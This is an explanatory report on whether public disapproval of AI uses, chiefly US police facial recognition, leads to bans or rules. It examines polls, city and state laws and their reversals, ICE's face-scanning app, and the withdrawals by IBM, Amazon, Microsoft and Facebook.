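# Does public disapproval of specific AI uses lead to restrictions on them?

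## How to tell whether disapproval led to a restriction

Polls regularly find that large numbers of people dislike particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and governments and companies have restricted some of those uses. For example, a number of American cities forbid their police to use facial recognition, and the European Union prohibits some software intended to read emotions. Other unpopular uses have spread anyway. A poll showing that people dislike a restricted use does not establish that their disapproval led to the restriction.

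*AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults, conducted in the first week of November 2021. In the survey, 46% thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good idea for society and 27% thought it would be a bad one. For driverless cars, 26% thought it would be a good idea and 44% a bad one. San Francisco had already barred its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, two and a half years before the survey, and was the first US city to do so (Associated Press, *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police*, 2019), although the survey figures alone would suggest that cities acted against driverless cars first.

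Disapproval is the share of people who tell pollsters that they oppose a specific use of AI or think it a bad idea. It doesn't include general unease about AI. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and it shows in attention, complaints, protests and votes. People can tell a pollster that a use is a bad idea and never think about it again, and a council has little reason to fear a backlash from them.

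A restriction is any law, rule, court order, contract decision or company policy that stops or narrows a use. Restrictions differ in strength. A binding ban forbids a use outright, while a narrowing rule allows it under conditions, such as prior approval. San Francisco's ordinance does both. It bans facial recognition and requires city departments to get approval for other surveillance tools from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The ban doesn't cover personal, business or federal use, according to ABC7 News in *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by local enforcement*. Cancelling a contract ends only one town's use of one supplier's product, and a later council can sign again. A voluntary company promise is weaker still in law, because the company can usually withdraw it, but it may reach further than a city ban if the company sells to thousands of police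 forces.

### Congruence and responsiveness

Political scientists measure the link between opinion and policy in two ways. Congruence means that policy matches what the majority wants. Responsiveness means that a policy becomes more likely as more people want it, whether or not it matches the majority. Suppose four towns are each deciding whether to ban the same police camera system. Most residents in every town want a ban, but only the town with the most opposition to the cameras passes one. This pattern fits responsiveness, but policy is congruent in only one of the four towns.

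| Town | Residents opposed | Majority wants a ban? | Council bans it? | Policy matches majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| B | 55% | Yes | No | No |
| C | 65% | Yes | No | No |
| D | 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bans are clearly associated with public opposition in these four towns. With a ban coded as 1 and no ban as 0, the best-fitting straight line relating bans to the percentage opposed has a slope of about 0.024. This slope measures responsiveness, so each additional percentage point of opposition is associated with a chance of a ban about 2.4 percentage points higher. But congruence, the share of towns where policy matches the majority's view, is only 50% (two of four).

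If B and C also pass bans, all four councils agree with their majorities and congruence doubles to 100%, but the slope rises only from 0.024 to 0.028. If instead at least 60% oppose the cameras in each of the four towns and every council bans them, congruence is still 100% but responsiveness is zero, because the outcome never varies.

Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, calculated both responsiveness and congruence for the same set of votes in American state legislatures. Across 66 comparisons, made law by law and chamber by chamber, responsiveness explained only 0.6% of the variation in congruence. In the California senate, every vote on a 2003 health insurance law matched the majority in the senator's district, while only 38.9% did on one of two insurance bills from 1999. Yet responsiveness was higher on the 1999 bill.

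Responsiveness is the main measure for asking whether disapproval leads to restrictions, because it shows whether more opposition makes a ban more likely. Congruence is the measure for the complaint that most people oppose a technology and politicians have done nothing. In the four towns, that complaint could be right even though opinion influences councils. Councils there act as if they need roughly 70% opposition before they will restrict a technology, so the majorities in B and C don't get the restrictions they want.

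Some policies allow a finer test than a yes-or-no ban does. *Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler, 2019) studies the minimum wage, where both what people want and what the law provides are in dollars, so the gap between them can be measured. With a ban, the analyst has to pick a cut-off for public support, normally half, and the conclusion can depend heavily on which side of it a poll falls.

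### How often policy matches the majority

It helps to know how often policy matches public opinion in general before reading much into a match between a poll and a ban. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) used national surveys to estimate support in each US state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. A state's policy was the one its majority favoured about half the time, as often as if states had chosen their policies by coin toss.

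Lax and Phillips also found that policy was highly responsive to public opinion on the specific policy, even after they controlled for other influences. Much as in the four towns, more support made a policy more likely, but the level of support at which states tended to adopt it was often far from 50%. Salience was among the largest influences on how well policy matched opinion.

A study with a different design found somewhat more agreement between legislators and voters. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law that the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* used 33 such referendums in ten states, on matters ranging from same-sex marriage to hunting wolves from aeroplanes. It compared 4,192 roll-call votes by legislators with the majority vote in each legislator's own district when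 the same law went to the public. The two agreed 66% of the time, whereas random voting by legislators would again have produced 50% agreement.

An advantage of the referendum method over polling is that voters judged the actual law after a campaign, whereas pollsters usually describe only the idea of a law to people who may not have thought about it. However, the sample of laws is unusual because citizens challenge laws they dislike. Matsusaka therefore treats 66% agreement as a lower bound. His data support this, since agreement was 79.6% on laws that voters upheld and 48.8% on laws they rejected.

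The legislators' own politics mostly decided the votes. When a legislator's ideology agreed with district opinion, the vote matched that opinion 92.9% of the time. When the two conflicted, it matched only 27.9% of the time. Legislators' ignorance of what voters want cannot explain all of these mismatches. In 2000, Alaska's legislature voted to allow the aerial hunting of wolves, less than four years after the state's voters had banned it by ballot measure. The bill passed the state House by 27 to 11, and voters then rejected it in 29 of the 40 House districts.

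None of those 33 laws concerned AI, so the figures can't predict what will happen with AI laws, but they do show how little can be concluded from a single case. If a majority opposes some use of AI and a legislature bans it, the match proves very little about whether opinion caused the ban, because policy often matches majority opinion even when legislators aren't responding to it. A mismatch is also weak evidence that opinion had no effect, because policy often differs from what the majority wants even in areas where opinion plainly has some influence. A handful of AI uses provides far too few cases for a regression, so the evidence has to come from the details of each case.

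### What to ask of each case

Judging a poll requires knowing what the pollsters asked, whom they asked, and who paid. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for US pollsters, lists what its members should disclose in *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026). The list includes the sponsor (and the original funder, if different), the population, how researchers recruited the sample, the dates, and the exact wording, along with any earlier text that might have influenced the answers.

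Pew does well on this list because it names its main funder, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and prints its full questionnaire. It asked the AI questions of a random half of its sample, 5,153 people, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. Before giving their opinion on police facial recognition, respondents read that police could use it to look for people who may have committed a crime or to monitor crowds. Later, 68% of them said it was not acceptable for police to scan people walking down the street. A campaigner and a police chief could therefore both quote the survey accurately to support opposite positions.

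The results also depend on how unsure respondents are counted. Just under three in ten respondents were unsure about each technology, so driverless cars had more critics than supporters but no majority against them. Excluding unsure respondents raises opposition to driverless cars from 44% to 63%, but raises opposition to police facial recognition only from 27% to 37%. Pew also did not ask whether governments should ban either technology, and people can think a technology is a bad idea for society without wanting it to be illegal.

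Polls are poor at measuring how much people care about an issue. Pew found that 21% of respondents had heard a lot about police facial recognition, compared with 26% for driverless cars. If awareness were a good stand-in for how much people care, driverless cars should have been the bigger issue. Actions that take more effort are better signs, such as attending a council meeting, filing a complaint, joining a protest or changing a vote. But the people who take these actions may be a small and unrepresentative part of the public, and a council may respond to them even when national opinion differs.

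The next step is to establish what rule followed, when, and who made it. These details explain much of the opening puzzle. Pew surveyed a national sample in November 2021, while the body that passed San Francisco's ban in May 2019 answers to that city's voters. The national figure of 46% in favour is therefore weak evidence of opinion in San Francisco, and the survey came too late to influence the vote. Polls and rules often differ in place and date like this, so it is fairer to compare a rule with the opinion, when it was made, of the people its makers answer to.

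The hardest part is working out whether the rule would have come without public disapproval, and whether it lasted. Nobody can observe a San Francisco whose residents did not mind facial recognition, but researchers can look for other causes that would have been enough by themselves. One common candidate is a trigger event, meaning a scandal, crime or revelation that suddenly draws attention to a use. The Los Angeles Times article *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traced the ordinance to the case of Denise Green, which set off a review of city policy in 2014. A licence-plate reader, a camera that records passing number plates, had wrongly flagged Green's car as stolen. Six officers forced her out of the car and onto her knees at gunpoint, and the city paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits.

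The review began with a different technology from the one the city later banned, and it was prompted by the police's treatment of one woman rather than a shift in the polls. This makes it harder to attribute the ban simply to public disapproval. The case may have made residents angry, or it may have directly influenced the officials who had to sign the settlement. Evidence of what supervisors heard from residents between 2014 and 2019 would help distinguish these explanations, but a national survey would not.

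A restriction needs to be checked again some years later, because governments repeal bans, add exceptions and decline to enforce them. If it disappeared as soon as public attention moved on, that would suggest the attention had produced it.

### Two traps

Studying only famous bans cannot show what disapproval achieves, because a researcher who looks for earlier disapproval will nearly always find it. In the example above, a researcher who visited only town D would find 75% opposition and a ban, and might well report that public opposition brings bans. The study would miss towns B and C, where majorities were also opposed but no ban followed. A list of AI uses has the same problem if it leaves out disliked uses that spread, so driverless cars belong on it alongside facial recognition.

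A study's starting point affects its results. Barabas (2016) re-examined earlier work on opinion and policy in the United States and found that responsiveness looked different depending on whether researchers started with survey questions and then checked what happened to policy, or started with the national legislative agenda and then looked for surveys. Pollsters often do not ask about concrete policy options. Some uses of AI have surely gone ahead without anyone polling the public about them, and a study that starts with polls will miss those uses, however carefully its author chooses among the polled ones.

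The other problem is that opinion may follow politicians. Voters who know little about a technology can take their view of it from the party they already support, so a poll showing support for a new law may reflect publicity about the law. The best evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from Denmark. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) surveyed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, while major parties, including the prime minister's, suddenly reversed their positions on unemployment insurance and early retirement. Supporters of those parties moved toward the new positions by around 15 percentage points compared with similar people whose party had not changed its position. Many went from opposing cuts to supporting them, even though the cuts affected real benefits.

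Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, took 70 real news articles about political proposals, made a version of each that left out the parties' positions, and showed the articles to 12,177 Americans. Mentions of party positions had mostly modest effects on readers' opinions. The two results are probably compatible, because a single article is brief exposure, while Danish voters heard weeks of argument in which their own leaders had changed sides. If so, the danger is greatest for uses of AI that party leaders have argued about loudly and for some time.

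American views of AI companies may already show voters taking cues from politicians. Republicans and Democrats rated these companies about equally in 2024, The Washington Times (2026) reported from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations. Two years later, under an administration that promotes AI, Republicans viewed the companies more favorably and Democrats much less favorably. The timing fits the idea that voters followed the White House, but it doesn't prove it, and the poll measured companies' reputations rather than opposition to specific uses. Still, the possibility is a reason to favor polls taken before the parties took sides. A survey that shows strong opposition a year before any prominent politician has mentioned the technology is better evidence that the public led than a dozen surveys from the week of the vote.

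## Facial recognition by US police

American police mostly use facial recognition to identify unknown people in photographs. Software compares the face in a picture, often a still from a security camera, with those in a database, such as a collection of mugshots. It returns the most similar faces for an investigator to review, according to the *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) from the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security equipment. The right person may not be among them. In 2020 Detroit police arrested and jailed Robert Williams over a false match, the first such case to become known in the United States.

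### What Americans told pollsters

Pew surveyed more than 4,200 adults in June 2019, a few weeks after San Francisco's ban. Smith (2019), in *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*, reported that 56% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. According to Biometric Update's *Majority of U.S. adults support police facial biometrics use*, 59% found it acceptable for police to use the technology to assess threats in public spaces. So when cities began banning police use of facial recognition, Americans trusted the police with it more than they trusted technology companies or advertisers.

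In Pew's November 2021 survey, 46% thought widespread police use of facial recognition was a good idea. This can't be read as a ten-point fall in support, because the earlier survey asked a different question. Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good* reports that 52% of people aged 50 and over thought it a good idea, compared with 40% of younger adults.

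Race made a larger difference to what people expected the police to do. Among Black adults, 48% thought police would definitely use the technology to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others, compared with 37% of Hispanic adults and 18% of white adults. Black adults were also more likely than white adults to say that false arrests would definitely increase (28% against 11%).

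Americans were stricter about what police do with a match than about the technology in general. Seven in ten said a match should not be enough evidence for an arrest if there was a small chance the program was wrong. But 61% accepted scanning people at public protests, which civil liberties groups regard as one of the worst abuses of the technology.

Two polls from organisations with ties to the technology industry show how much wording can affect such numbers. According to Futurism's *False Match*, the Center for Data Innovation put ten statements to 3,151 adult internet users in December 2018, using Google's survey service. The centre, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank funded largely by industry, published the results in January 2019 under a headline saying that few Americans wanted government limits.

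In the survey, 26% of respondents agreed that the government should "strictly" limit facial recognition, and nearly 45% disagreed. FedScoop pointed out that the survey didn't define "strictly". When the statement added that limits would come at the expense of public safety, agreement fell to 18% and disagreement rose to 55%. Respondents to that version had to assume that limits would make them less safe, which many may not believe. In Pew's later survey, 57% expected crime to stay about the same if police use of facial recognition became widespread.

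Campaigners for a ban could have used another result from the same poll. Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition* reported that support for police use was 59% if the technology was right every time and 39% if it was right 80% of the time. Much of the support evidently depended on people believing that the software was accurate.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, commissioned a poll of 1,018 Americans in 2020. Before any question about a ban, respondents answered questions about police use of facial recognition in cases involving child predators at schools, missing people with dementia, kidnapped children and victims of sex trafficking. Between 74% and 78% supported its use in those cases. Respondents then had to choose between banning a biased tool and working with its makers to improve it, with no option for the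 unsure, and 83% chose improvement. A later question, about a worrying police tool, included new government rules as a third option. The rules were chosen by 65%, police self-regulation by 22% and a ban by 13%.

The order of the questions surely helped the sponsor, but even so, only 35% of respondents thought a ban would make the police less capable of protecting the public, while 33% saw no difference and 32% thought it would make them more capable.

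Pew had no commercial stake in the answers and, like the industry groups, found that most Americans did not oppose police facial recognition. But a majority disapproved of some ways of using it, and many wanted rules.

### How the bans passed

About two dozen state and local governments restricted the technology between 2019 and 2021 anyway. Boston, Portland in Oregon, and New Orleans followed San Francisco in 2020. Minneapolis banned police use in early 2021, and later that year Virginia's legislature barred local police from using it unless a later law allowed it. Some measures were much narrower, such as California's three-year ban on using facial recognition with police body cameras.

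Maine restricted facial recognition more than most states did, but it did not ban police use outright. Its 2021 law prohibits the technology in most of government, including public schools, and puts tight conditions on police searches. Both chambers of the legislature passed it unanimously. The Maine branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had negotiated the text with the state police, the public safety department and the bill's sponsor.

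Civil liberties groups supplied most of the organised pressure elsewhere too. Next TV's *Pew: Majority OK With Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* noted that the digital rights group Fight for the Future announced it was stepping up its campaign for a ban on the same day in September 2019 that Pew published its finding of majority trust in the police. Campaigners could cite *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study did not measure how often police searches go wrong, because matching a face to a mugshot is a different task, but it gave council members a concrete charge of racial bias that they could repeat.

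A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, and the protests that followed gave city councils a reason to examine everything their police departments did. During the same weeks, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police. News of the Williams arrest came out a month after the murder. A government audit later found that six federal agencies had run facial recognition on images from the protests, according to VentureBeat's *Some segments of the public support facial recognition use by police*.

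A minority can win in these conditions because a city council is small and few people watch it. In San Francisco, six of the eleven supervisors make a majority. Pew found that people who had heard or read a lot about police facial recognition were more likely to think it a bad idea than people who knew little or nothing about it. If the same was true of residents who wrote to a council or came to its meetings, then council members heard from people who were more opposed than the public as a whole. The bans also caused little disruption. San Francisco's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, so the department could do without it.

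Organised campaigning did not always lead to restrictions. Bills to restrict facial recognition failed in at least 17 states during the 2020 and 2021 sessions, according to a Security Industry Association count in SDM, a security trade magazine. Nearly all of them would have banned or severely limited its use by state and local government. Legislators and witnesses objected that broad bans would harm public safety. The association opposes bans, but its list is a useful check against looking only at the places that passed one.

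The most striking failure is in New York, where Ban the Scan, a coalition of 27 organisations that includes Amnesty International and the New York Civil Liberties Union, was still campaigning for city and state bans in 2026. New York's police had run more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019. Police departments have reason to fight for tools they rely on, and San Francisco's police did not rely on facial recognition. This may explain more of the difference between the two cities than public opinion does, though two cities are too few to be sure.

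The city bans thus resulted far more from activism and events than from general disapproval. Most people nationally weren't asking for bans, and the push came from people who cared a great deal about the issue. Local opinion in San Francisco or Boston may well have been more hostile than national opinion, which could be one reason the campaigns succeeded there.

### The reversals

Several governments later repealed or loosened their restrictions. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* reported in May 2022 that Virginia would end its prohibition in July, a year after approving it. The law that replaced it lets local police use the technology under conditions, including accuracy standards. After a steep rise in homicides, the New Orleans council voted in July 2022 to let police use facial recognition again to investigate violent crime. Vermont loosened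 its near-total ban in 2021 to allow the technology in investigations into the sexual exploitation of children.

California's limit on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023, and the legislature has not replaced it. Supporters of a temporary ban have to assemble a new majority to renew it, possibly when fewer people are paying attention, whereas they could keep a permanent ban by blocking its repeal.

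Reuters attributed cities' retreat from bans to a surge in crime and increased lobbying by the companies that make the technology. The crime explanation fits New Orleans well, where police could point to unsolved killings. But homicides rose across the country in 2020 and 2021, including in Minneapolis and Portland, and those cities kept their bans. Perhaps rising crime gives police a good argument, and the outcome depends on how receptive the city council is.

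The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of crime, because vendors and police made the public safety case together. The form of Virginia's new law is some evidence of industry influence, because companies had argued for targeted rules instead of bans, and the leading vendors can meet the law's accuracy standard. But the standard also addresses the complaint about error rates, so a legislator who had voted for the ban because of bias could support the replacement without being lobbied.

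A swing in public opinion is the least convincing explanation for the repeals. The best available polls over time are from Morning Consult, which asked registered voters in June 2019 and August 2025 whether they supported the use of facial recognition software in general. Support rose from 42% to 48%, according to *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025). A six-point rise over six years can hardly account for a state banning the technology in 2021 and allowing it in 2022. Voters had never demanded the bans in large numbers, so politicians who repealed them had little to fear from the general public.

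### The rules that stand in 2026

Despite repeals, the US still has more restrictions on facial recognition than it did in 2018. The Security Industry Association counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on facial recognition in December 2025. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counted 15 states that limited police use at the end of 2024, up from a dozen in 2022. Laperruque works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for such limits, and the count includes New Jersey, where an appeals court created the rule. The city bans in San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis remain, and Ban the Scan cites them as models for New York.

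States have mostly chosen conditions on use. These were the main ones at the end of 2024, and a state can have several.

| Rule for police | States |
|---|---|
| Get a warrant or court order, or show probable cause | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Search only for serious crimes | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Tell defendants about the search | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
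| Never arrest on a match alone | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
| Meet testing and accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |
| Keep it off body cameras | New Hampshire, Oregon |

A warrant requirement is the strongest of these. Police in Montana must show a judge probable cause that the person in the image committed, witnessed or was the victim of a serious crime. Laperruque argues that this hinders detectives little, since a photograph of someone committing a crime is itself probable cause. But it stops officers from using the software to identify everyone at a demonstration. Utah's rule has wider exceptions, which appear to permit scanning crowds at places such as airports and public schools.

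The most common rule bans arrests based on a match alone, but it's weaker than it sounds because a match can still be nearly all the evidence, or it can contaminate the rest. In one case, a New York officer sent a witness the single photograph the software had picked out and asked for confirmation. Detroit's police now have stricter rules because Robert Williams and the ACLU sued and won a settlement in 2024. Officers must find other evidence before putting a matched person in a photo line-up, must use a different photograph there, and can't tell the witness about the match.

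In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, which was not among Laperruque's 15 states, based a similar rule on the Constitution. Alain Vizcay Osorio had spent time in jail over a bad cheque and then proved that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that the judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed and held that police can't arrest someone on an uncorroborated match. According to the complaint, the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads, but this did not protect him.

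These narrower rules are much closer to what Americans tell pollsters they want than the bans were. Seven in ten told Pew that a match should not justify an arrest, and seven states and a federal judge have taken a similar position. Nearly two thirds of NetChoice's respondents preferred new rules to a ban or to self-regulation. Ten of the 17 states where the industry association counted failed bills had some limit on police use by the end of 2024. States with such rules include conservative Montana and Alabama and liberal Maryland and Washington, which suggests that conditions are easier to agree on than bans.

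It is less clear whether public opinion produced the rules. Verasight's *Most Americans don't know what their state spends on facial recognition* reports that 52% of Americans surveyed in April 2025 said they weren't familiar with their state's spending on the technology, so legislators were probably not hearing much about the issue from ordinary voters. The ACLU and the police negotiated the terms in Maine, and the terms in Detroit came out of a lawsuit. Testing whether states respond to public opinion would require comparable polls in many states, but these surveys are national. The most reasonable interpretation is that opinion influenced which measures could last, while activists and scandals determined when and where anyone proposed them.

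Newer polls give legislators no reason to add restrictions. Majorities in Morning Consult's 2025 survey approved of law enforcement using facial recognition, although the gap in general support between Republicans and Democrats had grown from 6 points to 12 since 2019. A Harris Poll released in June 2026 found that 79% of Americans thought it acceptable for businesses to match faces on their cameras against a list of known violent offenders, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Three-Quarters of Americans Want 'On/Off' Switch for AI Surveillance* (2026). LiveView Technologies, which sells surveillance cameras, paid for that poll, and people would probably accept matching against "known violent offenders" more readily than against almost any other group.

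### Immigration agents and the limits of a city ban

City bans don't cover federal agencies, a gap that became more important in 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests people for deportation, scans faces on American streets with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone, and the app searches government databases and shows the person's details and whether they have been ordered deported. 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* reports, citing people who attended a border security conference, that an ICE official put the number of uses at more than 200,000. The app has made mistakes, and agents have used it on American citizens.

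In June 2026, 404 Media obtained an internal document describing a version of ICE's facial recognition app for local police. Officers in the federal 287(g) programme, which lets local and state police enforce immigration law, would use it to compare a face with more than 250 million government records. The app would then show an instruction either not to detain the person or to contact ICE with a reference code. The government would store each photograph for 15 years, including photographs of citizens. 404 Media counted 1,220 participating agencies in 32 states and two territories, and NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* put the number at about 1,300 later that month.

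It is unclear how many officers have the app. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that the document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, but also describes the project as still in development when ICE's privacy office approved it the next day. An app that appears to be the same one under another name was briefly on Google's app store in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, declined to give NPR details of how police use the app.

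A city that tried to extend a ban like San Francisco's to federal agents would probably lose in court. In July 2026 a federal judge paused a Philadelphia law that required federal agents to show badges and remove their masks. The judge ruled that the law probably violated the Constitution because it interfered with how the federal government operates (Law360, *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law*). A rule limiting the software that federal agents may use would face the same objection.

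A local council can keep its own police out of the federal programme, but not the other forces that patrol the same streets. Austin has banned police facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Maryland. But the Texas Highway Patrol, which does not answer to Austin's council, has joined the programme, so state troopers with the app could still scan faces in the city.

Only Congress or the courts could set a limit for federal agents, and Congress has passed no general limit on police facial recognition. Six Democratic members proposed a bill that would restrict ICE's own app and abolish the local version. Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that in September 2026 lawmakers also revived a broader bill, which would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to run biometric surveillance systems. Voters in Morning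 Consult's survey approved of police and national security agencies using facial recognition in general, but the survey took place before reporters revealed the version for local police. Approval of the technology in general is also a poor guide to what people think of officers scanning strangers to check their immigration status. Most people in Pew's 2021 survey objected to police scanning passers-by in the street.

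## Companies that stopped selling or using facial recognition

A city council can restrict only its own police force, but a supplier can stop selling to every force in the country at once. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on police use of their facial recognition within four days. In November 2021, Facebook switched off the system that recognised faces in its users' photographs. No law required any of these decisions.

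### Three announcements in one week

IBM was the first to stop, on 8 June 2020, two weeks after George Floyd's murder. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech*. Most of the letter concerned police reform and job training. Krishna also opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and proposed a national debate on whether police should use facial recognition at all.

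IBM set no end date for its withdrawal, but the withdrawal covered only "general purpose" technology, so the company could still build face matching for a particular customer. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* described IBM as "mostly" leaving the business. Krishna did not say how much IBM was giving up in sales. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, a commentary that reprints the letter, argued that the decision would cost IBM some business but free it from a product that could lead to lawsuits and boycotts.

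Two days later, Amazon published *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, a two-paragraph statement about its image analysis service. The moratorium covered only the service's facial recognition. Amazon exempted organisations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which use it to find trafficking victims and missing children. Private businesses could also keep using it. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to write rules. It gave no sales figure either.

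In 2020, Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition software for one year, which BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon will pause use of facial recognition software by police* (2020) called a major change of course for one of the technology's most strident defenders. Some advocacy groups called the pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). On 18 May 2021, shortly before the pause was due to end, Amazon extended it indefinitely (ACLU, 2021).

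On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had no plans to sell facial recognition to police until there was a national law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. That wording suggests Microsoft was promising not to enter a market rather than giving up customers. Microsoft later also withdrew a feature that inferred emotions from faces. As of 2026, Congress has not passed the national law that Smith set as a condition.

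### Why June 2020

General public opinion does not explain the timing well. In June 2019, Pew found that Americans already had little trust in technology companies' use of facial recognition, but Amazon kept selling the technology to police for another year. There is no comparable poll from June 2020, so support could have collapsed suddenly then. But Morning Consult found more support in 2025 than in 2019, so any collapse did not last.

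The research on racial bias was not new either. *Gender Shades*, then two years old, had found its highest error rate in IBM's software, as Consumer Reports noted. Research by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji in 2018 and 2019 had also shown bias in Rekognition, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Critics based their argument on these findings, and IBM asked for audited bias tests of AI used in law enforcement in its letter, but the findings don't explain why three companies acted in the same week.

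The ACLU revealed in 2018 that Amazon was selling facial recognition to police, and led a coalition against the sales for two years (ACLU 2020). Amazon's shareholders also voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products on 27 May 2020, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, but the company announced no change until two weeks later. The evidence for pressure from employees is the weakest. Neither IBM nor Amazon mentioned its staff, though according to the commentary on IBM's letter, employees' opinions mattered.

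Legal costs probably had little influence on the companies' decisions at this stage. News of Robert Williams's false arrest came out about two weeks after the announcements, and the lawsuits over mistakes by police customers came later.

This leaves the protests as the best explanation for the timing. Amazon did not say why it acted when it did (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*), but the protests had focused attention on how police use technology to track people. Once IBM had left, the companies that stayed would also have stood out. Congressional Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would limit federal use of facial recognition, so a company might have expected to lose some of this business anyway. All of this made a pause easier to accept than it would have been a year earlier. The long campaign had already established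 the demand, and the protests made it harder to refuse.

### Facebook's shutdown and the cost of lawsuits

Facebook decided to end a much larger system, and at a quieter time. More than a third of its daily users had opted in to face recognition, which found them in photos and videos and suggested their names as tags. On 2 November 2021, Pesenti (2021) announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that the company would end the system over the following weeks and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. A template is a numerical description of a face that the software compares with others.

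When Facebook ended face recognition, its automatic picture descriptions for blind users could no longer name people, which they had been able to do in about 4% of photos, and would only count them. The company gave no estimate of lost revenue. It kept DeepFace, its face recognition model, as the AI researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in a comment reproduced in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021). The parent company, which had just renamed itself Meta, could therefore have created new face templates later if it still had the photos.

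Pesenti, Meta's vice president for artificial intelligence, also said the company would continue to work on face recognition for unlocking accounts and devices, verifying identity and preventing fraud. Pesenti praised recognition that runs on a person's own device, and said Meta would explore it for "future computing platforms". The announcement described the changes as a move away from broad identification, and attributed them to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

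Pesenti did not mention the lawsuits against Facebook. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, and Facebook had faced a class action under that law, among other legal challenges, according to The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition*. The company settled an Illinois class action for $650 million in 2020. It later settled a biometric data suit from Texas for $1.4 billion, according to A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

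Breaking the Illinois law is expensive because damages apply to each violation. Plaintiffs in a 2026 case against Meta are asking for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. At those rates, a feature that scanned a million Illinois residents once each without valid consent could cost $1 billion if the company was negligent, or $5 billion if it was reckless. A small group of plaintiffs can bring such a case whether or not most Americans mind the feature.

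The order of events fits a legal explanation fairly well. Facebook settled in Illinois, then shut the system down the following year, in November 2021. The Texas settlement came in 2024, too late to have prompted the decision, although the company may have expected such claims. There is no sign that public opinion was at its most hostile at the time of the shutdown. In a Pew survey conducted that week, more Americans thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea than a bad one, though the question did not concern photo tagging.

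But legal cost can't fully explain why Facebook ended the system everywhere, since it could have switched it off only in Illinois and other states with similar laws. A single worldwide rule may have been simpler, or the company may have wanted good publicity. Its stated worry about future regulation is also a plausible reason.

### Meta's plans for smart glasses

Meta was working on face recognition again within five years, this time for the cameras in its Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal memo about plans for a feature called NameTag, according to Futurism. In early June WIRED found NameTag's code in the phone app that works with the glasses. Horne (2026) reported in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that core parts of it had been there since January, although Meta hadn't switched the feature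 on.

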